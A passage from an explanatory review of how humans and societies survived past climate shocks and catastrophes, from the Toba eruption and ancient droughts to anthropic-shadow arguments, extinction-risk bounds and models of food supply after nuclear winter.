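Cooling of more than about 2 °C would have mixed the lake to the bottom and destroyed its fine layers, which are intact. The chemical signs of mixing after Toba rose by only a quarter of their range over the surrounding 450 years. Park and colleagues therefore estimate that the cooling was at most about 0.5 °C, and they conclude that the eruption is unlikely to have affected people in Africa much. The estimate assumes that mixing rises in proportion to cooling, and it applies to one region near the equator. Park and colleagues also found that Toba erupted in the northern winter, which would have sent more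 of the sulphur north, so Europe and Asia may have cooled more.

Archaeological sites also show that people lived through the Toba eruption. At Dhaba in northern India, Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found similar stone tools from before and after it. They found no human bones with the tools, so the toolmakers' species is inferred. At Pinnacle Point in South Africa, people stayed on after Toba's ash fell. People at a site in Ethiopia ate more fish after the eruption, probably because the river shrank into pools where fish were easy to catch.

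Arabia may be an exception. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in occupation between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and suggests Toba as a possible cause. But a long dry period would explain a 20,000-year gap better than a disturbance of a year or two, especially since the gap may have begun before the eruption.

Toba is therefore reassuring about large eruptions but weak evidence about severe climate change. If the African results are right, people there survived a mild, brief shock, which does not show that they could have survived a worse one.

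### A possible near-extinction 900,000 years ago

Geneticists have proposed a much longer crisis among the ancestors of modern humans. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that only about 1,280 breeding individuals were alive at any time between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The total population would have been larger, since it included children and others who did not breed.

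A population's past size affects how soon its family lines merge when traced back in time. In a population of N breeding individuals, two copies of a gene have a 1 in 2N chance of coming from the same parental copy in the previous generation. The chance that they merge within t generations is:

P = 1 − exp(−t ÷ 2N)

The proposed bottleneck lasted 117,000 years, or about 4,900 generations of 24 years. With an effective population size of 1,280, about 85% of pairs of genetic lineages that reached the bottleneck, traced back in time, would merge within it, compared with about 22% at a size of 10,000. Early merging leaves less time for separate mutations to build up, so a bottleneck changes how many mutations are rare and how many are common today, a tally called the site frequency spectrum. Hu and colleagues' program, FitCoal, searches for the population history that best matches this spectrum.

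The spectrum reduces whole genomes to a short list of counts, and very different histories can produce nearly the same list. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, showed this by constructing a history with a mild decline and no sharp bottleneck, whose spectrum was very similar to the one Hu's history predicts. They then simulated genomes from the mild history and ran three programs on them. Relate and MSMC2, which use more of the information in the genomes, roughly recovered the mild decline, while FitCoal incorrectly reported a severe bottleneck.

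Deng and colleagues also noticed that Hu's team found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others. These populations separated less than 100,000 years ago, so a crisis 900,000 years ago should have left genetic traces in all of them. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, compared the bottleneck model directly with the data and found that it fits worse than a similar model without the bottleneck.

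Members of the original team defended the result in July 2026 in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which checked FitCoal against ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories of the spectrum and was far more accurate than mushi, the program Deng's team had used to construct the mild history. FitCoal also detected a bottleneck in simulated data that contained one, but mushi did not. The team now reports no significant difference between African and other populations.

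This answers the objection about Africa if the new analysis holds up, but it only partly answers the others. A program that detects real bottlenecks may still report false ones, which was Deng's main complaint. Mushi's failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Deng's team deliberately set it to avoid sudden changes in population size. But mushi's accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate spectrum could have misled FitCoal in the team's test.

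The fossil evidence is inconclusive. Hu's team points to a gap in the African and Eurasian record at about the right time, but in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer replies that a severe global crisis should have left more of a gap everywhere. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* fits the genetic data with two ancestral populations that split about 1.5 million years ago and later mixed, and it places a sharp bottleneck in one of them just after the split. If so, one group shrank while another group of our ancestors lived elsewhere, and the lineage as a whole may not have been close to extinction.

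Neither the bottleneck nor the idea that a change in climate caused it has yet been proven. If the bottleneck did happen, it would support both sides of the dispute. A lineage that lasted 117,000 years with so few members would have been remarkably persistent, but a single epidemic or run of bad seasons could have ended it. As with the mammals that outlived the dinosaurs, the fact that the lineage survived is only weak evidence of how likely it was to survive.

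### Humans and Neanderthals in the last ice age

The evidence from the last ice age is much firmer. *Homo sapiens* lived through repeated climate swings about as abrupt as Greenland's warming at the end of the ice age. During the same period, the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia disappeared.

*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* reconstructs two crises from DNA. In the first, about 65,000 years ago, most older maternal lines vanished and a single line spread across Europe, though some older lines survived in a refuge in the south-west. The Neanderthal population then fell rapidly after 45,000 years ago and reached a minimum around 42,000 years ago, when the area with a suitable climate was also at its smallest. But modern humans were spreading through Europe at the same time, and Neanderthals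 had survived earlier ice ages. Competition, small isolated groups and climate probably all contributed, and researchers cannot yet separate their effects.

The survival of *Homo sapiens* offers only limited reassurance, because Neanderthals disappeared even though they made tools, used fire and hunted large animals. Intelligence and technology did not guarantee that a human species would last. *Homo sapiens* was more widespread, which probably helped it survive.

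Many regional populations of modern humans fared badly. *Human population dynamics in Upper Paleolithic Europe inferred from fossil dental phenotypes* concludes from the shapes of teeth that newcomers replaced the people of western Europe, while the eastern population continued. As the ice approached its maximum, settlements on the eastern European plains became smaller and more scattered, and small mobile groups probably visited them from refugia further south. *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia* (Fernández-López de Pablo, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2019) uses radiocarbon dates to trace an Iberian population that grew as the ice age was ending, then shrank around the time the climate turned sharply cold again.

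Humans survived the ice age, which is good evidence that the species can tolerate large and rapid changes of climate. It is much weaker evidence that the people of any one place can. Ice age humans were foragers with no cities or harvests to lose, and they could often move when conditions worsened.

### Drought and the Akkadian Empire

The Akkadian Empire, often called the first empire, united much of Mesopotamia from about 2334 BC and broke up around 2150 BC. In 1993 the archaeologist Harvey Weiss and his colleagues linked its fall to a severe drought. They had found that people abandoned Tell Leilan, a city in the rain-fed farmland of north-eastern Syria, and did not return for about 300 years.

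Later records confirmed that the region became drier. A seabed core from the Gulf of Oman contains a layer rich in windblown dust from about this time. In 2019 Stacy Carolin and her colleagues published a more precisely dated record from a stalagmite in northern Iran. Its chemistry indicates that dust increased abruptly about 4,260 years before 1950 and remained high for 290 years.

Those dates don't fit easily with the simplest account, in which drought brought down the empire. By those dates, the dry period began around 2310 BC, when the empire was young, and ended around 2020 BC. By the usual chronology, which may be wrong by decades, the empire lasted through about 150 years of dry conditions. Another strong state, the Third Dynasty of Ur, then governed southern Mesopotamia for most of a century before the dry period ended. Southern farmers watered their fields from rivers, so they depended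 less on local rain. Some northern cities, including Tell Brak, also kept part of their population.

Ancient texts blame the empire's fall on invaders from the mountains and describe struggles over the throne. There is fairly good evidence that drought emptied much of the rain-fed north, which would have deprived the empire of grain and taxes. The evidence that drought brought down the empire is weaker.

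### Drought and the Classic Maya

The link between drought and political breakdown is stronger for the Maya. Between about 750 and 910 AD, dozens of cities in the southern Maya lowlands, in present-day Guatemala, Belize and Mexico, stopped putting up dated monuments to their kings. Most of the cities' inhabitants eventually left or died.

In 2018 Nicholas Evans and his colleagues measured the chemistry of water trapped in crystals from a lake in Yucatán. They calculated that annual rainfall during the droughts of this period was 41–54% lower than today, and up to 70% lower at the worst times. A stalagmite from north-western Yucatán, which Daniel James and his colleagues described in 2025, records individual seasons. Between 871 and 1021 the rains failed eight times for at least three years in a row, the longest failure lasting 13 years. Maya farmers depended on summer rain for their maize,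 and many cities stored their drinking water in reservoirs, so such droughts could have ruined them. The failures may also have discredited kings who claimed to bring rain through ritual.

But drought cannot explain the whole pattern. Both records come from the north, while the political breakdown began in the wetter south. Dos Pilas, a southern city, fell in 761 during a war, more than a century before the first of the eight droughts recorded in the stalagmite. Chichén Itzá flourished in the dry north for part of the same period. Drought was probably a major cause of the later abandonments, but warfare, rivalries and worn-out land had already weakened many cities.

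The Maya went through a societal collapse, as Kemp and colleagues use the term, because their political systems broke up and never returned in the same form. But farming villages survived, new cities grew in the north, and several million people speak Mayan languages today.

### The Little Ice Age

Statistical studies of the past thousand years cover many more societies. Halstead reviews two 2011 papers by the geographer David Zhang and his colleagues, who found that wars, epidemics, rising food prices and population losses were more common in cold periods. The Little Ice Age, from about 1400 to 1900, was often only 0.2–0.3 °C colder than the warm period before it. In 2010 the economist Richard Tol and the climate scientist Sebastian Wagner found that the link between cold and war in Europe weakened as the Industrial Revolution approached. They attributed this to better farming and less dependence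 on agriculture.

Halstead infers that economies become less sensitive to the weather as they grow, and that past harm from cooling is weak evidence about the effects of warming. He also doubts the studies because the climate and population figures are uncertain, researchers can choose periods and categories that fit their theory, striking results are more likely to be published, and many other things changed at the same time as the climate.

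These doubts are reasonable, but if the data are too poor to show that cold caused wars, they are also too poor to show firmly that the link faded or that warmth was harmless. The results also varied by region. In Zhang's data, the medieval warm period was good for Europe but bad for the Middle East and North Africa.

### How researchers choose their cases

Famous collapses are a biased sample of past climate shocks, because a drought that brought down a kingdom attracts more study than one that farmers survived. In *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (2021), Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues argue that such biases affect the whole field. Researchers often overlook how much a climate shift varied from place to place, even though a continental average may be a poor guide to rainfall in one kingdom. They also often take historical sources at face value,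 when a chronicler may have had political reasons to blame the weather.

Degroot and colleagues ask researchers to trace how a change in climate altered local conditions and how people then responded, and to state the uncertainty at each step. They apply this approach to many cases and identify five ways populations survived and often prospered. Some exploited new opportunities, as farmers in the eastern Roman Empire did when winters became wetter. Others relied on varied foods, drew on trade, reformed their institutions or moved.

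In *Bucking the trend*, Plunkett and Swindles (2022) similarly criticize researchers who infer causation from events that seem to coincide. They reconstructed land use at a remote upland site in the north of Ireland, using volcanic ash layers of known age to establish the dates. People kept using this marginal land through the climate swings of the past thousand years.

These cases show that a harsher climate does not always bring collapse. They cannot show how often societies survive, though, because researchers who look for resilience also select which cases to study.

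### Recovery from 154 downturns

The broadest comparison so far covers 16 regions and 30,000 years. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of human activity. They looked for times when the index fell well below its expected growth and found 154 of these downturns. They then measured recovery as:

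Recovery = 2|b − x| ÷ (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is the level of activity at the start of the downturn, x is the lowest level and e is the level at the end. A population scores 1 if it regained all the lost activity and 0 if it regained none. The median score was 0.64, which corresponds to regaining about 78% of the lost activity. Activity fell by more than half in about a third of the downturns.

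Populations that had more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more fully. The frequency of downturns was more strongly linked to the size of the loss than to the recovery. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than some other groups, including coastal fishers and gatherers. Riris and colleagues suggest that farming made populations more vulnerable, but that they also learned to cope through repeated exposure.

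The lesson is plausible, since people who expect bad years store food, vary their crops and keep up ties with neighbours. But part of the pattern may come from how the team measured frequency. They divided the running count of downturns in a region by how long the downturns lasted, so shorter downturns counted as more frequent. If short downturns also tended to be shallow, higher frequency would go with smaller losses even if nobody had learned anything. The sample also left out studies that reported no downturns.

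"Recovery" has a narrow meaning here too. The median downturn lasted 98 years, so most people alive when it began died before it ended. The index also cannot distinguish the descendants of survivors from newcomers who settled on empty land, so a region's recovery may reflect immigration, which cannot restore the population of the world as a whole.

### Applying these cases today

The Akkadian and Maya collapses were local and left most of the world's people untouched, so neither is a precedent for the collapse of every society at once. But a local disaster also leaves people somewhere to go. Global warming affects every region, though unequally, so there may be fewer good places to move to. Ancient states could bring food to places where harvests failed only on a small scale. Modern trade can bring in more, but it can also spread shortages.

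Another objection is that most of the damage came from cooling or drought rather than heat. This objection is weaker for drought, because warming is expected to make droughts worse in many farming regions. Past droughts are therefore relevant even if they came with cooling. Of the 48 downturns that Riris and colleagues attribute to the environment alone, 31 involved dry conditions. Cooling was the recorded disturbance in only four of all 154 downturns.

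The strongest reason for discounting these cases is that the societies were poor. Most people farmed, food stores were small, and one or two failed harvests could mean famine. Modern societies have fertiliser, irrigation, weather forecasts and emergency aid, and only about a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture. But this protection is uneven. Halstead himself warns that many poorer countries have had little lasting growth, and that climate change may leave a significant share of them worse off than they are today.

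However, the 2.7 °C of warming projected for 2100 is roughly ten times the temperature difference associated with the Little Ice Age. That ratio exaggerates the contrast with past shocks, because global averages hide larger regional changes, and the Maya droughts were severe. Still, Kemp and colleagues note that the Earth last had sustained temperatures more than 2 °C above pre-industrial levels over 2.6 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only a small part of the time since, so it has not lived through a lasting climate that warm, either during the ice age or since farming began.

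Large farming societies have existed only in the Holocene, and people still cluster in a narrow range of climates. Kemp and colleagues map the places where the average annual temperature exceeds 29 °C. About 30 million people live in such places now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. By 2070 the number could reach 2 billion, many of them in already fragile states. This projection assumes rapid population growth and fairly high emissions, with 2.8 °C of warming by about 2070, decades earlier than current policies imply. It includes everyone who would live in extreme heat and does not estimate how many would die or move away. Air conditioning and a move away from outdoor work would help those who could afford them.

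When a state failed in the past, people also had simpler ways to live. Maya farmers could leave a city and grow maize in a village, and some northern Mesopotamians probably turned to herding. Before farming, everyone lived by foraging, but by most estimates the world then held no more than about 10 million people, little more than 0.1% of today's population. Most people now live in towns and have never had to find or grow their own food, and much of the game that foragers hunted is gone. A few groups might manage to live by foraging, which would help the species survive, but nearly everyone else would still depend on farming.

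## What survival so far can and cannot prove

Humans survived ice ages, droughts and the Toba eruption, which suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. Researchers can roughly estimate that risk from how long humans have existed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall took this approach in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) because a list of known hazards, such as asteroids and eruptions, might leave out some that nobody has discovered.

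### How a track record limits a risk

Suppose the chance of extinction is m in every year. The chance of lasting n years is then:

S = (1 − m)^n

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 87,000, a species would have about a 10% chance of lasting that long. If the risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance would be less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider it almost certain that the yearly risk is below 1 in 14,000, and likely that it is below 1 in 87,000. Those limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1% per century.

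These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. The 10% is the share of species facing a risk of 1 in 87,000 that would last 200,000 years, not the probability that the risk is that high. Calculating that probability would also require a prior judgement of how likely each level of risk is.

A longer record gives a tighter limit, so the result depends on when the count starts.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of lasting so long | Yearly risk that leaves about a one-in-a-million chance |
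|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The limits for the genus are less reassuring than they seem because they apply to the survival of the whole lineage, not of each species in it. *Homo* has lasted two million years, but Neanderthals, *Homo erectus* and other species within it died out during that time.

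Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with the extinction rates of other species and the frequency of disasters. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. That rate is below the limits based on 200,000 years of survival but above the limit of 1 in 870,000 based on the whole genus. Asteroids at least 5 km wide strike about once every 6 million years, and even a list of 18 mass extinctions gives a rate of one per 30 million years.

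Volcanoes are the only hazard that appears to conflict with the limit. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which would exceed the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year if each one caused human extinction. But at that rate, humans have already survived about a dozen.

### Why the limit leaves out human-made warming

The calculation assumes a constant risk. The limit still holds if the risk has fallen, but not if it is new or has grown. The limit covers natural swings in climate, because early humans faced them too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly exclude human-made climate change, along with nuclear and biological weapons.

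A new hazard has a short record, which rules out very little. If a hazard has existed for 100 years, the same formula at the 10% level gives an upper limit of about 1 in 44 a year. That limit assumes the danger has stayed constant, but the world has kept warming. The true risk may be much lower than 1 in 44 a year, but a century of survival cannot show that.

Modern conditions also make some natural hazards worse, as when air travel spreads a disease. We can still learn a little about these hazards from humanity's past survival. For example, anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous.

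### The anthropic shadow

Even for natural hazards, a record of survival may mislead, because people can examine only a past that led to their existence. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this observation selection effect leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that could have prevented their existence.

Let P be the chance that such a disaster happened during some past period, and Q the chance that the line leading to observers survives it. By Bayes's rule, the chance that observers will find the disaster in their past is:

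PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If a disaster has a 50% chance of striking each of 1,000 planets (P = 0.5), and the line leading to observers has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1), then the disaster strikes 500 planets and observers appear on 50 of them. Observers also appear on the 500 planets that escape. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have a disaster in their past, while the real chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, because nobody is left to find the traces of a disaster that kills everyone.

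Ćirković and colleagues see a possible sign of the anthropic shadow in the Earth's impact craters. None of the largest craters is geologically recent, with Chicxulub the only clear exception. This is weak evidence, because very large impacts are so rare that a short recent period would probably contain none anyway.

Evidence from beyond the Earth can reduce the bias created by our own survival. Astronomers can count the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit and watch for exploding stars in other galaxies. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark used the Earth's age to estimate how often cosmic disasters sterilise whole regions of space. If such disasters were frequent, observers would probably live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that these disasters strike less than once in a billion years.

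The shadow could also weaken the limit on human extinction risk. People needed time to develop language, writing and science before they could date their own fossils. If that always took 200,000 years, anyone able to estimate the risk would find a 200,000-year record of survival, however high the risk had been.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that its effect is usually small. If the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate, the bias can move the stricter limit only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because, if the risk were high, only species that developed quickly would ever produce scientists. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, those scientists would typically look back on about 1,000 years of survival, not 200,000.

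The bias is severe only if science almost never develops early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

### The case that the shadow cancels out

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. The formula above assumes that observers exist and describes what they will find. But life lasting long enough to produce observers is itself evidence that deadly disasters are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels out the effect of assuming that observers exist.

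Suppose, for example, that each great eruption has a 90% chance of ending life, and geologists find one eruption in the past 11 million years. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each million years is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

Among histories in which life survives, 39% have exactly one eruption if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2, but only 10% do if it is 1 in 11. So for anyone who takes survival for granted, the record favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1, an effect called the anthropic shadow. However, life would have had only a 1 in 720 chance of surviving under the higher figure, compared with 39% under the lower one, so survival favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1. Together, the two favour the lower figure by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by exactly the same ratio.

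The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion using a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. The player must then play a second round and can choose either gun. Someone who thinks that survival carries no information has no reason to keep the same gun. Yet players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 0.1% chance. One commenter objected that survivors should leave their survival out of the calculation, since they could never have observed anything else, but later withdrew the objection.

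### Where the two sides part

The dispute is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the history of the Earth and faces no danger herself. She could have found that life there had died out, so its survival is good evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. An Earthling with the same records knows everything relevant that she knows. They differ only in which planet they are on, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate.

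A defender of the shadow can reply that the Martian is watching one particular planet, whereas observers can only ever find themselves on a planet where life survived. With enough planets, life will survive on some of them even if the odds are terrible. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, develop a view that could support this reply. They propose that people should reason as if chance had picked them from among all observers. A person's existence then supports a theory in proportion to the probability that the theory gives to there being any observers at all:

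1 − (1 − p)^N

If there are a million suitable planets, a person's existence is strong evidence against the chance of observers arising on any one of them being far below 1 in a million, but it cannot distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 2. Brewer and colleagues are writing about the origin of life, not catastrophes, but by the same reasoning, life's long survival on Earth would reveal little about the odds of survival on a typical planet.

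A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, holds that a person's existence favours theories with more observers, because they offer more chances for that person to exist. This removes the shadow, since dangerous universes would contain fewer observers and so be judged less likely. Brewer and colleagues object that it also lets people conclude, from their existence alone, that the universe is full of life. Thomas tries to avoid choosing between such principles by starting from the everyday rule that people should match their expectations to the chances they know.

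According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, the shadow appears only if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their own planets' histories, and that comparison is arbitrary. The comparison is easier to defend for the billions of years before Earth had any observers than for the past 200,000 years, when people might have developed science sooner. The shadow therefore remains a serious possibility for claims about how often planets stay habitable, but it makes little difference to the limit on human extinction, or none if Thomas is right.

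### A simulation of 100,000 planets

The Earth has stayed habitable for three to four billion years, although the Sun has brightened by about 30% in that time. Most researchers credit stabilising feedbacks, such as the weathering of rock, which may remove carbon dioxide faster when the climate is warm. The alternative is that many planets began with life, most lost it, and observers live on one of the lucky ones. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell describes how he came to test this possibility, which he says Earth scientists almost never mention.

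Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, simulated 100,000 planets with one equation:

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

T is the surface temperature, t is time, and f(T) is the warming or cooling that a planet's feedbacks cause at each temperature. φ sets a slow drift in temperature, such as the warming from a brightening star. Tyrrell chose the feedbacks at random, so some planets tended to return to a mild temperature while others moved further from it.

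Each planet went through 100 runs of up to three billion years. Every run had a new starting temperature and a new set of random shocks, representing events such as eruptions and impacts. A full run averaged 12,000 small shocks of around 2 °C, 220 medium ones of around 8 °C and two or three large ones of around 32 °C. A run failed as soon as the temperature left the range from −10 to 60 °C.

Both feedbacks and luck affected whether the simulated planets stayed habitable. Of the 10 million runs, 1.45% succeeded. A total of 8,710 planets succeeded at least once, but only one succeeded all 100 times. The University of Southampton (2020) reports that about 8,000 of the successful planets stayed habitable in fewer than half of their runs, and about 4,500 in fewer than a tenth. If feedbacks alone had decided the outcome, each planet would have succeeded either every time or never, while if only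 luck had mattered, all the planets would have had about the same chance of success.

Tyrrell also asked whether a planet that stayed habitable would do so again if it started over. On average, such planets had a 39% chance of staying habitable in a second run. He concluded that Earth's long habitability was probably not inevitable.

The same figure supports Thomas's point that survival is informative. One success raised a planet's expected chance of succeeding again about 27-fold, from 1.45% to 39%, because planets with stabilising feedbacks were much more likely to succeed. Even so, most planets that succeeded once would have failed on a second attempt.

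The model was likely to show that survival depended on both luck and feedback, because Tyrrell built both into every simulated planet. He tested 37 other versions, with different shocks, feedbacks and temperature limits, and both mattered each time. But the success rates varied greatly, and nobody knows how strong feedbacks are on real planets, so 39% is not an estimate for the Earth. Even if it were, a 61% chance of failure spread evenly over three billion years is about 1 in 30 million per century, which would not imply much danger soon.

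### What the fossil record leaves out

The first step of the argument from past survival relies on fossils, which can reveal disasters that the ancestors of humans survived. Fossils cannot show how often comparable planets lost all complex life, because they all come from a planet that kept it. We can use Tyrrell's simulation to reason about those other planets, but it cannot replace observations of them.

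Selection bias is much less of a problem for the many lineages that humans do not descend from. People could probably exist whether or not crocodilians and turtles had survived the asteroid, so the fates of those groups are a fairer sample. The same is true of the heavy losses among the mammals of western North America.

In a speculative essay, Alexey Turchin and two anonymous coauthors apply the anthropic shadow to global warming. They fear that the Earth could tip into a "moist greenhouse", with an average temperature of about 57 °C or more. If an earlier warming such as the PETM had caused this, nobody would be here to notice. They infer that the tipping point may be closer than past warm periods suggest, and that fairly small human actions could push the Earth past it.

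This argument fails if the tipping point is a fixed temperature. The Earth did not tip even at the peak of the PETM, so a fixed threshold must be higher than that peak temperature, regardless of who observes it. Turchin and his coauthors reply in effect that the threshold also depends on the Sun's brightness, greenhouse gases and the release of methane from the seabed, and that today's warming is unusually fast. Those differences matter, but researchers can test them directly using climate physics, and the anthropic shadow is not evidence that any of them has lowered the threshold to a temperature we could reach.

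The record for civilisation is far shorter, since industrial society is only about 200 years old. At the 10% level, 200 years without a worldwide collapse rules out only a yearly risk above 1 in 87, or about 68% per century. Any argument that the real risk is much lower has to rest on evidence about food, trade and conflict.

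## Models of human survival in prolonged darkness and extreme heat

No society that depends on power grids and global trade has lived through years of darkness or a climate several degrees hotter than today's, so researchers use models to estimate how people would fare. Darkness is relevant because it was probably a major cause of death after the Chicxulub impact. If people could survive similar darkness, that would support the claim that humans are more adaptable than the animals that died. Heat is the more direct concern, since carbon dioxide warms the planet without blocking sunlight.

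### Harvests under a soot cloud

Most modelling of darkness concerns nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would spread around the world. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues put six amounts of soot into a climate model. They used the resulting sunlight, temperature and rainfall to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and changes in the ocean to simulate fish catches.

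In the nuclear war simulation with the most soot, 150 million tonnes, cropland cooled by as much as 14.8 °C within two years and lost about 70% of its sunlight. Calories from crops fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish could not make up the shortfall, because the world's crop harvest has 24 times the dry weight of its wild fish catch.

| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of population |
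|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | India and Pakistan | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | India and Pakistan | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | India and Pakistan | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | India and Pakistan | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | The United States and its allies against Russia | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

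The shares are percentages of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. To count those without food, Xia's team assumed that each country would feed as many people as it could at 1,911 kilocalories a day and that the rest would get nothing. The team also assumed that countries stop trading food, that stocks run out in the first year, and that people eat half the grain now used as animal feed.

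On these assumptions, hunger alone would kill more than 25% of the world's population, the threshold for a global catastrophe, if a war produced 37 million tonnes of soot. The model projects mass death but not extinction, because about a billion people would survive even the largest war it covers.

The result depends heavily on how people use and share food. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted nothing and divided the food equally worldwide. The model leaves out changes that could help, such as farmers planting hardier crops, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make things worse.

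Researchers also disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a team led by Jon Reisner predicts less soot and a milder outcome than Xia's team does. The disagreement matters a great deal for assessing the danger of nuclear war, but less for understanding how people would cope once the sky was dark.

The Chicxulub impact may have produced far more soot than any of these wars. In 2017 Charles Bardeen and his colleagues simulated the effects of 15 billion tonnes of soot, which is 100 times Xia's largest amount and an estimate based on the soot in the boundary clay. In their simulation, it was too dark for photosynthesis for more than a year. Estimates of the soot vary, but in the darker simulations, farmers would harvest nothing for a year or two, and people would have to live on stored food or food that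 grows without sunlight.

### Stored food and food without sunlight

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that the world has roughly 900 million tonnes of grain in stock at the end of a season. A kilogram of grain supplies about 3,500 kilocalories. At the ration Xia's team used, the stocks would feed 8.2 billion people for a little over six months. Livestock and food in shops and homes would extend this, but probably not to two years.

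The same grain could feed about 2.2 billion people for two years, or 1% of humanity for 55 years if it did not spoil. Stocks therefore could not prevent mass death after a Chicxulub-sized impact, but they make it seem unlikely that hunger alone would kill everyone. To survive on this grain, a group would have to control and protect a store, and much of the grain is in China.

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in a 2014 book that the world could feed everyone even without the Sun. Dead trees and fossil fuels hold a great deal of energy that can be turned into food. Mushrooms grow on logs, cattle can digest some plant matter that people cannot, enzymes can break wood down into sugar, and some bacteria make protein from natural gas.

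Florian Jehn and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms in tropical seas could expand within 9 to 14 months to replace about 15% of the food people eat. Seaweed contains so much iodine that people could not safely eat much more. It also needs some light, so it would help after a nuclear war but not in complete darkness.

The main weakness of these proposals is that they assume working industries. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets for a scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, but it lists the state of industry, energy and trade among its significant uncertainties and notes that even the COVID-19 pandemic caused substantial disruption. A plant that makes sugar from wood needs electricity, enzymes, spare parts and workers who have food. A nuclear war would destroy many such plants, while an asteroid would spare most of those far from the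 crater but bring deeper darkness.

Some of the basic research is also at an early stage. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* screened a concentrate made from red maple leaves for toxins, which people would need to know about before eating large amounts of leaves. Xia's team thought it would be hard to switch to new foods in time for the second year. The proposals could save billions of lives if governments prepared for them, but nobody has tried to feed a country this way.

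### Islands, shelters and the impact that would kill everyone

In Xia's simulations, Australia could still feed its people after the largest war because its wheat harvest changed little or even grew. This result depends mostly on how well the model represents wheat. New Zealand also did better than most countries because the surrounding ocean keeps its climate mild. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island countries as refuges in 2022 and ranked both among the most promising.

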